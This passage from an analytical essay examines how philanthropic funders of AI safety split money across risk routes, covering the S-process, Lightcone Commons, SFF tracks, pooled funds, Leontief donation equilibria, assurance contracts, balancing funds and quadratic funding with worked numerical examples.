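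The distribution of exposed money across routes matters as much as its amount. Suppose three routes have $100 million each, and half of the $300 million comes from AI shares that then lose 80% of their value, leaving $180 million. If the exposed money was spread evenly, each route has $60 million, and overall safety S falls from 100 to 60 for any value of ρ. If it instead paid for all of the misalignment work and half of the misuse work, the routes are left with $20 million, $60 million and $100 million, and S falls to 49 if ρ = 0, 39 if ρ = −1, and 20 in the weakest-link case. Funders whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could limit this damage by keeping some money in every route.

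There is some reason to expect funding to be uneven. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities cover misuse and the safety of AI models, but not limits on how fast companies may develop AI. Donors who hold shares in a company may hesitate to fund campaigns to restrict it. Astralis has gone furthest to avoid this conflict of interest. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy, and it says that none of its dozen or more donors dominates. It expected to give about $100 million in 2026, or 5% of the total.

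Funders with separate money can still share opinions. If two funders each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject it 9% of the time. That rises to 30% if they always reach the same verdict because they ask the same people, so the second funder doesn't improve the applicant's chances.

The real funders fall somewhere between. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. So does Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation hired the head of that programme and also hired a senior Coefficient employee to lead its work on disease. Berger said that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation overlap in several areas and compare notes. This helps them avoid the waste from secret grants, but applicants turned down by one may find that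 the other has already heard why.

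## How do shared grant rounds combine several funders' judgement and money?

In a shared grant round, applicants apply once, several evaluators assess them, and one or more funders pay for the grants. The main method is the S-process (S stands for simulation), which Jaan Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs its rounds this way. In 2026 Habryka opened a second platform, Lightcone Commons, that uses a version of the S-process.

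### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes the procedure in outline, and the fund's yearly announcements add detail.

1. The funders choose the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Early rounds had six, and recent ones have had twelve.
2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the applicant's funding rises. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
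3. Each funder draws a similar curve for every evaluator, showing the value of letting that evaluator direct another dollar.
4. The software simulates the spending in small steps. Each step goes to the evaluator the funder currently values most, and from there to that evaluator's best remaining applicant. Money from one evaluator moves the applicant down every other evaluator's curve.
5. The funder looks at the resulting grants, adjusts them if necessary and decides how much to give.

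Suppose Ann and Ben evaluate three applicants, one for each of three routes. The table shows how much each of them values an applicant's first, second, third and fourth million dollars.

| Applicant's route | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10, 7, 5, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Misuse | 9, 2, 0, 0 | 8, 1, 0, 0 |
| Competition | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 4, 2 |

A funder with $6 million trusts Ann and Ben equally, so they take turns directing $1 million at a time. Ann starts with misalignment and Ben with misuse. Ann would have funded misuse next, but Ben already has, and she values a second million there at only 2, so she gives misalignment another million. Ben then funds competition, Ann gives misalignment a third million, and Ben gives competition a second. Misalignment ends up with $3 million, competition with $2 million and misuse with $1 million. If Ann and Ben had each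 spent $3 million without knowing the other's plans, both would have funded misuse, and by either's estimate the second million there would have done little good.

The split between routes depends heavily on which evaluators the funder trusts. If Ann allocated all $6 million, the routes would receive $4 million, $1 million and $1 million. If Ben allocated it, they would receive $2 million, $1 million and $3 million.

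Ben could get more of what he wants by misstating his views. If he rated the first million for misuse at 5 instead of 8, he would fund competition on his first turn and leave Ann to pay for misuse. Competition would then get $3 million and misalignment $2 million. By his true values, Ben would score 32 instead of 30, while Ann would score 32 instead of 36. This is the giver's dilemma with evaluators in place of donors. Habryka told Chen that the funder should move last partly to check for evaluators who rank a good applicant low because they expect somebody else to pay. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. In this example, though, Ben's ratings would look odd only if he praised the misuse project more in his written notes than in his curve.

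An applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to be recommended for a grant. To balance this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adds a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the others', so it favours applicants that most evaluators like moderately. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $676,000 came from the simulated evaluator. It recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nearly all of it from one group of three evaluators and none from the simulated one.

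### Can the curves represent complementary routes?

SFF's announcements describe one curve per application and no way to make the value of one grant depend on what another applicant receives. In the mechanism that Brandt and colleagues studied, by contrast, a donor's satisfaction depends on the funding of every cause on their list.

If each route has only one applicant, this limitation doesn't distort how a fixed budget is split. In the CES form, S is the same for every route at any moment, so the ranking of routes for the next dollar depends only on w_j/G_j^(1−ρ), which involves only the route's own funding. An evaluator can draw that as each route's curve, and the software will divide a fixed budget correctly for any ρ below 1. The product model works the same way, because a route's complacency doesn't depend on the other routes. The curves still misstate how much good the whole budget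 does, which matters when a funder decides how much to give.

Giving every applicant the same curve can split the money badly when several of them work on the same route. Suppose an evaluator has $12 million, considers misalignment and competition equally important, and takes ρ to be 0. Five equally good laboratories work on misalignment and one group works on competition. The evaluator wants $6 million for each route. But if the evaluator gives all six applicants the same curve, each receives $2 million, so misalignment gets $10 million and competition gets $2 million. Overall safety S is then 4.5 instead of 6.

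The evaluator can correct this by dividing each laboratory's curve by five, which produces the $6 million split. But suppose another evaluator gives one of the laboratories $6 million. That laboratory's curve falls, but the other four don't change, even though their route now needs less money. The first evaluator's $12 million then brings total funding to $11.3 million for misalignment and $6.7 million for competition, when it could have brought each to $9 million.

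Evaluators can notice this during their discussions and redraw their curves, and the funder can adjust the final amounts. But with hundreds of applications, somebody would have to keep running totals for each route and tell everyone when they changed. SFF's announcements don't mention such totals.

The software also doesn't allow a curve to rise, so it can't represent a minimum scale. If a project needs $2 million to start, the first million is worth nothing by itself and the second might be worth 12. The evaluator has to enter something like 6 and 6 instead, and the simulation may stop after the first million.

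SFF does let outside money affect an applicant's rating in one way. In 2025 applicants could choose to receive some of their funding as Matching Pledges, which pay out only as other donors give. These applicants got a boost in the algorithm to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. Almost $10 million of the $34.33 million took this form. The boost doesn't connect different routes, and it may favour routes that other donors already like, since organizations working on them will find it easiest to raise the matching money.

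### What the tracks did

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its main round into tracks since 2024. According to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the Freedom and Fairness tracks have their own evaluators, who focus on those values. The Freedom Track is about how to avoid concentrations of authority. This is close to the concentration-of-power route, where outsiders can find the least evidence of funding, so the tracks could look like a way to reserve money for a neglected route.

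The table shows how much money each track's evaluators recommended, in millions of dollars, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) advance estimate in brackets. The 2024 figures come from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the 2026 results from Manifund.

| Round | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
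| 2024 | 11.8 (3–10) | 3.3 (1–3) | 2.3 (1–3) | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 2025 | 15.0 (6–12) | 14.0 (2–4) | 1.8 (2–4) | 3.6 | 34.3 |
| 2026 | 13.5 (10–20) | 31.2 (2–4) | 8.0 (2–4) | 10.4 | 63.1 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 Main Round recommended 115 grants, with Tallinn funding just over half of the total and Dustin Moskovitz the rest. SFF had already run rounds with more than one funder in 2021, although Manifund calls the 2026 round the first. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) names two funders, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, and another SFF round later that year had three.

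The Freedom Track received $31 million in 2026, nearly eight times the top of its estimate, but that money may not all have gone to work on concentration of power. A track is a group of evaluators, and evaluators in every track may fund any eligible application. In 2025, the Freedom Track's three evaluators directed $14 million, while applications flagged only for freedom received $1.1 million and those flagged for both freedom and fairness received $10.7 million. The track's largest grant went to MIRI. SFF warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions had become less meaningful.

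The estimates didn't act as limits either. Freedom Track evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each in 2026, compared with $2.2 million for Main Track evaluators. The funders probably valued one or more of the Freedom Track evaluators highly, but SFF hasn't published the funders' curves. The tracks gave people with a particular outlook a say in the round, but didn't control how much money went to each track.

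The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three themed rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are closer to separate budgets. The fund estimated $2–4 million for each, and each round's evaluators consider only applications submitted to its theme. None of the themes covers a way that AI could cause a catastrophe. The fund had not announced the results by 1 November.

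A round that divides its money unevenly between causes can still be the right response to what others fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity in the round. Coefficient Giving spent far more than SFF on biosecurity that year, so SFF's evaluators had good reason to leave most biosecurity funding to it.

### Who can stop a grant?

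SFF published its main recommendations on 30 September 2026, within the month it had promised, but applicants had trouble before then. Around 40 people whom SFF calls Speculators can approve quick Speculation Grants between rounds, from a combined budget of about $20 million. Habryka told Chen that SFF had suddenly blocked these grants to all advocacy organizations, after about 25 groups had been led to expect money. He guessed that the delayed grants totaled between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time, but Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds, acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said, as Manifund quotes him, that the company had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended.

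The dispute partly reflects a weakness in the rule that one enthusiastic evaluator can secure a grant. The rule protects good projects, because several independent evaluators are unlikely to all reject one by mistake. But if a project would do harm, perhaps by making politicians hostile to safety work, and each of twelve independent evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly liking it, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. A funder that notices the problem can still remove the grant at the end.

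SFF responded by forming an Advisory Organizations Panel for grants where people dispute whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Nine outside organizations joined by invitation, and SFF asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, giving a positive or negative opinion or abstaining on each. SFF says the panel cannot approve or veto grants, and that SFF's earlier messages wrongly suggested it could. SFF has named four of the nine members. Three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received funding recommendations in the 2025 round, so members may be giving opinions on groups that compete with them for money.

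The company that runs the rounds can also affect several funders at once through its rules. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Habryka worries that such rules discourage legitimate work. A rule against advocacy would exclude that work for every evaluator and funder in the round.

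### Lightcone Commons

Habryka announced his platform in July 2026 in *Lightcone Commons*. Funders and evaluators each submit a funding order, which lists what they would pay for and how much funding each item should reach before they move to the next. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $10 million, the other has $5 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. If only the first wants the project to receive $400,000, it pays the last $100,000 alone.

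This removes the advantage of announcing last, because the order in which funders sign up doesn't affect who pays, but funders can still gain by understating their interest. In the earlier giver's dilemma, Fund A could rank its second-choice project first and leave Fund B to pay the full cost of the shared project. B could object, since a round closes only when every funder approves its own final grants, but it couldn't prove that A's ranking was false.

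Each funder can see the likely results before committing, and if one changes its grants, the others may change theirs. This gives funders much of what they need to reach the pooled optimum without a formal agreement. Habryka says that if the changes don't settle, he will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Funders who have approved their grants must pay within two months or lose access to future rounds, which should make their promises more reliable than an announced yearly budget.

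According to the launch post, Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on $10 million from others. According to Manifund, the other funders on the tentative list planned to give about $14 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without his share, they would have been slightly short of the required $10 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million, but by November the estimate on the site had risen to about $45 million, with no indication of who supplied most of the increase.

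Recommendations were due around 23 October. On 1 November the platform still hadn't published a total or a list of grants, though Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that day that it had received $275,000. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how the round divided its money between routes, or whether the funders moved their grants in response to one another.

Lightcone Commons does not let one funder block another's grant. This protects unpopular work, including work on neglected routes, but leaves each funder to judge whether a project is harmful. The platform can coordinate only the money given through it. Together, SFF and Lightcone Commons account for about 6% of the giving that Manifund expects from its 13 funders in 2026. Their evaluators need to know about Coefficient Giving's much larger grants and treat them as fixed.

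### Pooled funds run by one team

Funders can combine money more simply by putting it in one fund and letting a single team choose the grants. Astralis does this with its Shared Horizons fund. According to Manifund, it raised and spent more than $30 million on over 15 grantees in its first 18 months. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview opens its private funds to donors who give more than $100,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised over $30 million from several donors.

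| | SFF round | Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the grants | Evaluators, weighted by the funders | Evaluators, funders or both | One team |
| When donors commit their money | After seeing the proposed grants | After seeing the proposed grants | Usually before the team picks grants |
| How often it can pay | One main round a year, plus quick grants | Every three months at first, with monthly rounds planned, plus quick grants | At any time |

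A single team can handle complementary routes more easily. If it funds one misalignment laboratory, it can immediately rate the next one lower and look harder at competition. The S-process leaves this adjustment to conversation between evaluators. A single team also needs no rule for dividing costs, because its donors give to the same fund, though they can still free-ride by giving less.

The main drawback is that donors depend on one team's opinions. Mowshowitz thinks large regranting organizations tend to be bureaucratic and conservative and to make correlated mistakes, though as a paid evaluator on Lightcone Commons he has an interest in the alternative. Habryka is concerned about trust, because wealthy people struggle to find someone they would let manage most of their money and often settle for a friend or relative. With the S-process, donors see where their money would go before they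 give it, and the evaluators never hold it.

If the routes are strongly complementary, a pooled fund loses little by relying on one team's view of how to divide money between them. It loses more by relying on one team to choose projects within a route, because several evaluators are more likely to spot a good group that one team would miss.

The two arrangements can also be combined. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that is closing, is spending about $2 million through Lightcone Commons. Habryka also invites other funds to bring their own staff as evaluators.

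### Time, conflicts of interest and shared opinions

SFF asks each evaluator to work about 30 hours. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications, which leaves less than nine minutes for each. He says he has always spent more than the allotted time, sometimes several times as much. SFF requires evaluators to familiarize themselves with every application, but not to assess them all. Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would have directed about $175,000 an hour.

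Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their interests, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. This saves evaluators time, but an application that takes a neglected approach may not be reviewed by anyone. Under SFF's rule, every evaluator would at least glance at it. Habryka suggests that funders spend two or three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they have to choose among evaluators they don't know, and about 50 if they pick the projects themselves.

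Many of the best-informed evaluators work for organizations that apply. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the Main Track's six evaluators in 2025. SFF's evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, and their fellow evaluators vote on whether they should step aside. The Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000 of its $1.6 million, which is consistent with this process having worked. But stepping aside from one application doesn't stop an evaluator from marking down rival applications, or evaluators from favoring each other's employers.

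Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, evaluates applications on it, and leads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money they direct, on top of the platform's 3% fee. If they directed $45 million, 15 evaluators would together earn up to $900,000. The 2% pays for work that SFF's evaluators find exhausting, but it also gives Lightcone Commons evaluators a reason to favour large grants and to recommend what funders already like.

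Shared rounds may also reduce the number of independent opinions. At least three of the evaluators on Lightcone Commons (Mowshowitz, Soares and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten) have also evaluated for SFF, so applicants they reject in one round may face them again in the other. In both rounds, evaluators can discuss applications and see at least some of each other's notes, so one evaluator's confident mistake can spread to the others and then to every funder who relies on them.

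Discussion also corrects mistakes, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. SFF keeps each evaluator's initial and final curves, and evaluators may publish their own if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. If enough did, outsiders could see how far evaluators' opinions converged during a round, and whether the applicants who lost money as a result were concentrated on particular routes.

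## Which mechanisms are designed to keep funding balanced across routes?

In the S-process, routes stay balanced only if evaluators notice what their colleagues have funded and redraw their curves. Other mechanisms build balance into the rules for dividing the money. The one that best fits complementary routes is by Brandt and colleagues, and it assumes that donors have Leontief preferences. The version of their paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in December 2025 presents the mechanism as a way to fund complementary public goods in general, such as a city's security and transport.

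### A rule for donors with different lists

Brandt and colleagues write donor i's satisfaction as

u_i = min over x of δ(x)/v_{i,x}

Here δ(x) is the total that charity x receives from all donors, v_{i,x} is the weight donor i gives that charity, and the minimum covers only the charities on the donor's list. Suppose a donor gives a malaria charity a weight of 2 and a deworming charity a weight of 1. If the charities receive $100 and $80 in total, the ratios are 50 and 80. The donor's score is the smaller ratio, 50, so only more money for the malaria charity can raise it.

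Each donor contributes a fixed sum. The distribution is an equilibrium if no donor could raise their score by moving their own money, which means each donor gives only to the charities with the lowest ratio on their list.

In the paper's example, one donor has $900 and another has $100. The first wants three charities, here called W, X and Y, to receive equal amounts, and the second wants the same for Y and Z. The table shows what happens if each donor first ignores the other and they then take turns adjusting their donations.

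| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their money evenly | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| The large donor adjusts | $317 | $317 | $317 | $50 |
| The small donor adjusts | $317 | $317 | $267 | $100 |
| The large donor adjusts again | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

In the last row, neither donor wants to move any money. The large donor's score is 300, the same as in the first row, while the small donor's score has doubled from 50 to 100. The first plan wasted $50 on Y, which was already the better funded of the small donor's two charities.

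The result would be very different if the donors had linear preferences, meaning that each cared only about the total received by the charities on their list. Moving a dollar from W to Y would leave the large donor no worse off and make the small donor better off. Y is the only charity that both donors value, so the only efficient outcome would send all $1,000 to Y. That makes sense if the charities are substitutes. But if W, X and Y each block a different route to catastrophe, funding only Y leaves open two of the three routes the large donor wants blocked.

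### Why the donors end up there

Any set of donors has only one equilibrium distribution. Suppose there were two. The total is the same in both, so some charities must receive less in the second. Consider the group of charities that each lose the largest proportion of their money. Anyone who gave to one of them in the first equilibrium did so because it had the lowest ratio on their list. Its ratio has now fallen by a larger proportion than that of any charity outside the group, so in the second equilibrium that donor gives only to the group. The group therefore receives at least as much as before, which contradicts the assumption that it lost money.

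The equilibrium is also efficient. Suppose a different division of the same money leaves no donor worse off. A donor's score depends on the charities they pay for, so none of those charities can receive less. Every funded charity has a donor paying for it, so no charity can lose money, and because the total is fixed, none can gain any either.

A donor can't do better by misstating their weights to whoever calculates the result. The lie would help only if every charity they were paying for ended up with more. Take the one of these that grows by the smallest proportion, and group it with all the charities that grow by at least as much. By the same reasoning as before, any other donor who pays for this group after the lie was already giving it their whole donation, and so was the liar. The group therefore has no new source of money, so its total can't have grown.

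Donors can also reach the equilibrium without a central body by repeatedly adjusting to each other's published gifts. If they weight the charities on their lists equally, each adjustment makes the charities' totals less uneven, which lowers the sum of the totals' squares. In the example, this sum falls from 305,000 to about 303,000, then to 282,000 and finally to 280,000, where it can fall no further. A slightly different measure works for unequal weights.

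The donors have to take turns, though. Suppose two funds have each put all of their $50 million into misalignment, and both want misalignment and misuse to have equal amounts. If one moves its money to misuse, they reach the equilibrium. If both move at once, misuse has $100 million and misalignment has nothing, and they can keep switching back and forth together forever.

### What it would take in AI safety

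The rule assumes that the donors have already set their budgets, so it prevents poor allocation but not underfunding. If a funder in the earlier three-route example moved $30 million of the $100 million to global health, the rule would still divide the rest evenly, giving each route $23.3 million instead of $33.3 million.

The rule also balances only the routes that donors list, so a route that nobody lists gets nothing. Suppose a fund with $90 million lists misalignment and misuse, a fund with $10 million lists those two and concentration of power, and each fund weights its routes equally. If the funds ignore each other, the routes receive $48.3 million, $48.3 million and $3.3 million. In equilibrium they receive $45 million, $45 million and $10 million. This triples the money for concentration of power, but that route still gets less than a quarter as much as either of the others.

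To use the rule, funders would have to state a weight for each route, which should reflect the cost of guarding it. The funders on Manifund's list publish priorities, but these don't show whether a funder wants misuse to have half as much money as misalignment or twice as much. Stating weights would also reveal disagreements, but the rule can't settle them because it treats weights as preferences, not as evidence that other funders could learn from.

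Funders would also need to see a running total for each route. Manifund or one of the shared rounds could keep these totals, but somebody would have to decide which route each grant belongs to. Epoch AI's data on AI progress, for example, may help on every route, and counting its $68 million towards just one would make that route look better funded than it is.

Most grants can't be taken back once paid, so the donors in the table couldn't have adjusted as they did. Suppose they have $900 and $100 to give every year, and both split their money evenly in the first year. From then on, the small donor gives everything to Z and the large donor keeps its three charities equally funded. Z is $50 short of its equilibrium total after one year and still $50 short after ten, but the shortfall has fallen from 50% to 5% of what Z should have received. A poor initial split therefore matters less over time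 if funding stays steady. It matters more if the first year's money was meant to create organizations that could use the later money.

A minimum scale is harder to handle. If Z needs $150 to start work, the small donor's $100 achieves nothing, and splitting the same money evenly between two charities might achieve nothing at either. The protection against lying also depends on strict complementarity, and it fails at ρ = 0, as the example of two funds and three routes showed.

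Among AI safety funders, the closest thing to this process is the preview that Lightcone Commons gives funders before they pay. But a funding order goes through projects one at a time, while a donor with Leontief preferences would increase funding for several routes together. If the platform accepted the same project at several funding levels, a funder could approximate this by listing a project on each route at $1 million, then the same projects at $2 million, and so on.

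### Conditional offers

A funder can also make its gift depend on what others do. *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) describes two people who each value a dollar given to a charity at 75 cents, so neither will give alone. If they sign a contract to give 50 cents each, the charity gets a dollar and each is 25 cents better off.

Governments have made offers of this kind. The United States authorized up to $1 billion for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, on condition that the American contribution didn't exceed a third of the total. Under this announced share limit, the United States could contribute up to 50 cents for each dollar from other countries.

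Conditional offers suit the earlier case of two routes that are useless without each other, where a fund that paid alone scored 0. Suppose Fund A offers $10 million for work on misalignment, on condition that work on misuse also gets $10 million. If Fund B agrees, both score 20. If B refuses, A keeps its money and scores 6, so A can make the offer without estimating how likely B is to join.

In the giver's dilemma described earlier, how A and B split the cost of the $10 million project depends on who makes the offer. A could offer to pay half if B pays the rest, or just $1 million on the same condition. B would score 10.6 by accepting the smaller offer and at most 10 by refusing, so it should accept. A would then score 15.4, compared with 13 from an even split. Either offer gets the project funded if B accepts, but B might reject the smaller one out of annoyance or make its own offer first.

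If two donors each promise to match the other, their promises don't determine how much either pays. Conitzer and Sandholm propose that each donor instead submit a bid stating how much they would give for every possible combination of total donations to the charities. A computer then looks for an outcome in which no donor pays more than their bid allows and the payments cover what the charities receive.

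A bid of this kind can express complementarity, but with three routes and totals from zero to $200 million in steps of $10 million, a funder would have to fill in 9,261 figures. The simplified bids that Conitzer and Sandholm analyse are much shorter, but they add up the benefit from each charity separately, so a donor can't state that misalignment work is worth more once misuse is covered. Leontief weights would be a compact alternative, using three numbers to describe how a funder wants three routes balanced.

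Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that finding the best outcome, or even one close to it, can be extremely hard computationally when there are many bids. This hardly matters for AI safety, because if 13 funders each make one all-or-nothing offer, there are only 8,192 combinations to check.

More seriously, no mechanism can guarantee an efficient outcome, even with one charity and very simple bids. Donors who still hold their money can understate what a project is worth to them and leave others to pay. Brandt and colleagues avoid this result because their donors have already committed their budgets and can influence only where the money goes.

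Instead of collecting donations in a central account, the organizer can tell each donor which charities to pay and then check that they did. Donors can name in advance the charities they refuse to support, which would suit funders with restrictions. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of an environmental activist who would otherwise have to write a cheque to a right-wing political party. Good Ventures could likewise take part without paying for work it has ruled out, though each exclusion may change the best outcome.

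AI safety funders already make conditional offers, such as Tallinn's pledge to Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Matching Pledges. These offers depend on how much money goes to one round or one applicant. To balance funding across routes, an offer would have to depend on funding for other routes, for example by promising $20 million for misalignment once others have committed $10 million to competition. Any large funder could make such an offer in a public letter, as long as it was willing to spend the money elsewhere if nobody responded.

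### Refunds for projects with a minimum scale

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) considers projects that are useless below a certain size. For example, townspeople can hold back a flooding river only if they build a dike six feet high, and work on a lower one is wasted. A person might refuse to help because they expect others to build the dike anyway, or because they expect too few others to turn up. The second problem would remain even if everyone in town hated free-riding.

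An assurance contract solves the second problem. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people sign up, so nobody's effort is wasted. If the mayor requires everyone to sign, free-riding becomes impossible, because the dike won't be built if anyone refuses. But if signing up takes even a little effort, people who expect others not to sign won't sign either. There are then two equilibria, one where everyone signs and one where nobody does.

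A dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for signers if the contract fails. An entrepreneur pays each signer F if fewer than K people sign, and collects S from each signer if at least K do. Suppose everyone has to sign for the project to go ahead, and it is worth more than S to each person. If all the others sign, a person gains by signing because the project then goes ahead. If somebody else refuses, the person still gains F by signing. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, so everyone signs and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example where a person pays $80 towards a good worth $100 to them, and gains $20 if the contract succeeds.

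For the two routes that are each useless alone, a sponsor could collect conditional pledges of $10 million from each fund and promise $1 million to either one that pledges if the other doesn't. If B pledges, A scores 20 by pledging and 6 by staying out. If B stays out, A scores 6.6 by pledging, because it gets its money back with the bonus, and 6 by staying out. So A should pledge in either case. The sponsor risks $1 million to bring about $20 million of work. With five funds and five routes, it could cost the sponsor $4 million if four funds pledged and the fifth refused.

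The bonus is expensive if the sponsor doesn't know what the project is worth to each person. Tabarrok considers a case with many people where the sponsor knows only that their values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Under the terms that maximize profit, the project goes ahead only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the price. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an online post, makes a related argument that these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who all value a good above some minimum.

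AI safety has fewer and better-known funders than the crowds this criticism is about, so a sponsor can ask a dozen foundations what they think of a proposal before offering a bonus. But a foundation that is confident the contract will fail may pledge to a project it doesn't want in order to collect the bonus. The sponsor would have to limit the offer to funders it believes are interested in the project.

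Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, and Tabarrok took part in much of it. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that paying the bonus only to early contributors was very effective at getting people to cooperate early and made projects more likely to reach their targets. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on the blog Tabarrok writes for, describes an experiment in which several owners had to agree before a sale could go through, and owners who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without it. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) tested a similar payment outside the laboratory, in a pilot that asked individuals to pay farmers to manage their land differently.

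Refunds would also have helped the students in Corazzini and colleagues' experiments, who lost every token they gave to a project that missed its target. But the students still wouldn't have known which of the four identical projects to choose. If several new safety organizations each offered a refundable pledge at the same time, funders could still spread their pledges so thinly that no organization got started and all the money was returned.

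Manifund, which already collects donations for public proposals, could run such contracts, and so could a large funder acting as sponsor. Tallinn's pledge to Lightcone Commons worked partly like an assurance contract because it protected him from funding the round almost alone, but it offered the other funders nothing if the round failed.

### A fund that moves last

In Brandt and colleagues' model, each donor gives to the least-funded charity on their list. If most funders won't do that, a single fund could do it for the whole field by waiting until the others have committed their money and then giving to the least-funded route until it has as much as the next.

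Suppose other funders give $60 million to misalignment, $30 million to misuse and $10 million to competition, and each route costs the same to guard. A balancing fund with $50 million first gives $20 million to competition, raising it to the same level as misuse, and then splits the remaining $30 million equally between the two. The table compares this with giving the same $50 million in proportion to what the others gave, using the CES formula with equal weights. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

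| | Totals for misalignment, misuse and competition | S if ρ = 0 | S if ρ = −1 | S in the weakest-link case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 60, 30, 10 | 26.2 | 20 | 10 |
| $50 million in proportion | 90, 45, 15 | 39.3 | 30 | 15 |
| $50 million from a balancing fund | 60, 45, 45 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 45 |

An even split of the whole $150 million would give an S of 50, so a fund with a third of the money can make up most of the loss. How much it can make up depends on how concentrated the other gifts are. If the other funders put all their money into one of three equally costly routes, a balancing fund needs twice as much money as they have to bring the other two routes up to the same level.

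On Manifund's figures for 2026, Coefficient Giving could in principle balance three equally costly routes by itself, as long as the other funders put no more than about $617 million of their $852 million into any one route. But Good Ventures won't pay for everything, and much of Coefficient's money is already committed for several years. A fund that can support the work Good Ventures avoids could therefore be useful even if it were much smaller.

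A balancing fund also gives donors more reason to free-ride. Suppose the donors who gave $10 million to competition decide to spend it on another cause. Without the fund, competition would lose the full $10 million. With it, competition and misuse each end up with $40 million instead of $45 million, so the donors lose only half as much of the work they care about. The fund could cap its grant to each route at some multiple of what others give it, but this share limit would withhold the most money from the routes that others neglect most.

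It is hard to define which fund gives last when funders make grants all year. Two balancing funds could each wait for the other, and a neglected route may need money in January to hire people by the summer. A fund could reduce both problems by choosing fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, and counting only signed grants. It could also pay part of its budget early to whichever route looked least funded and keep the rest to correct imbalances later. Other funders would have to report their grants by those dates, including unpublished ones.

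The nearest existing example is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which looks for urgent gaps, but its manager judges projects individually rather than following a rule about routes. A balancing fund would need to act as quickly, with an agreed estimate of what each route costs to guard and enough grantmakers to find good projects on the most underfunded route. That last requirement may be the hardest to meet, because a neglected route usually has few organizations to fund.

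### Why quadratic funding favours popular routes

Quadratic funding is a matching scheme for many small donors, and it doesn't necessarily keep funding balanced across routes. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposes giving each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one person gives $10,000, the project receives $10,000. If 100 people give $100 each, the project receives (100 × 10)², or $1 million, and a sponsor pays the extra $990,000.

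Quadratic funding subsidizes donations to correct for free-riding. The more people a project helps, the smaller the share of its value each person considers when deciding what to give, so the subsidy rises with the number of contributors. If people are selfish and know how much each public good is worth to them, this produces the best amount of each good. But Buterin and colleagues assume that the goods don't interact, so their result doesn't cover complementary routes.

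Suppose 400 people give $100 each to work on misalignment and 25 people give $100 each to work on concentration of power. Misalignment has 16 times as many donors but receives 256 times as much money under the formula, $16 million compared with $62,500. Another $100 gift would add $80,100 to misalignment and only $5,100 to concentration of power. The formula therefore widens the funding gap between the two, while a balancing fund would close it.

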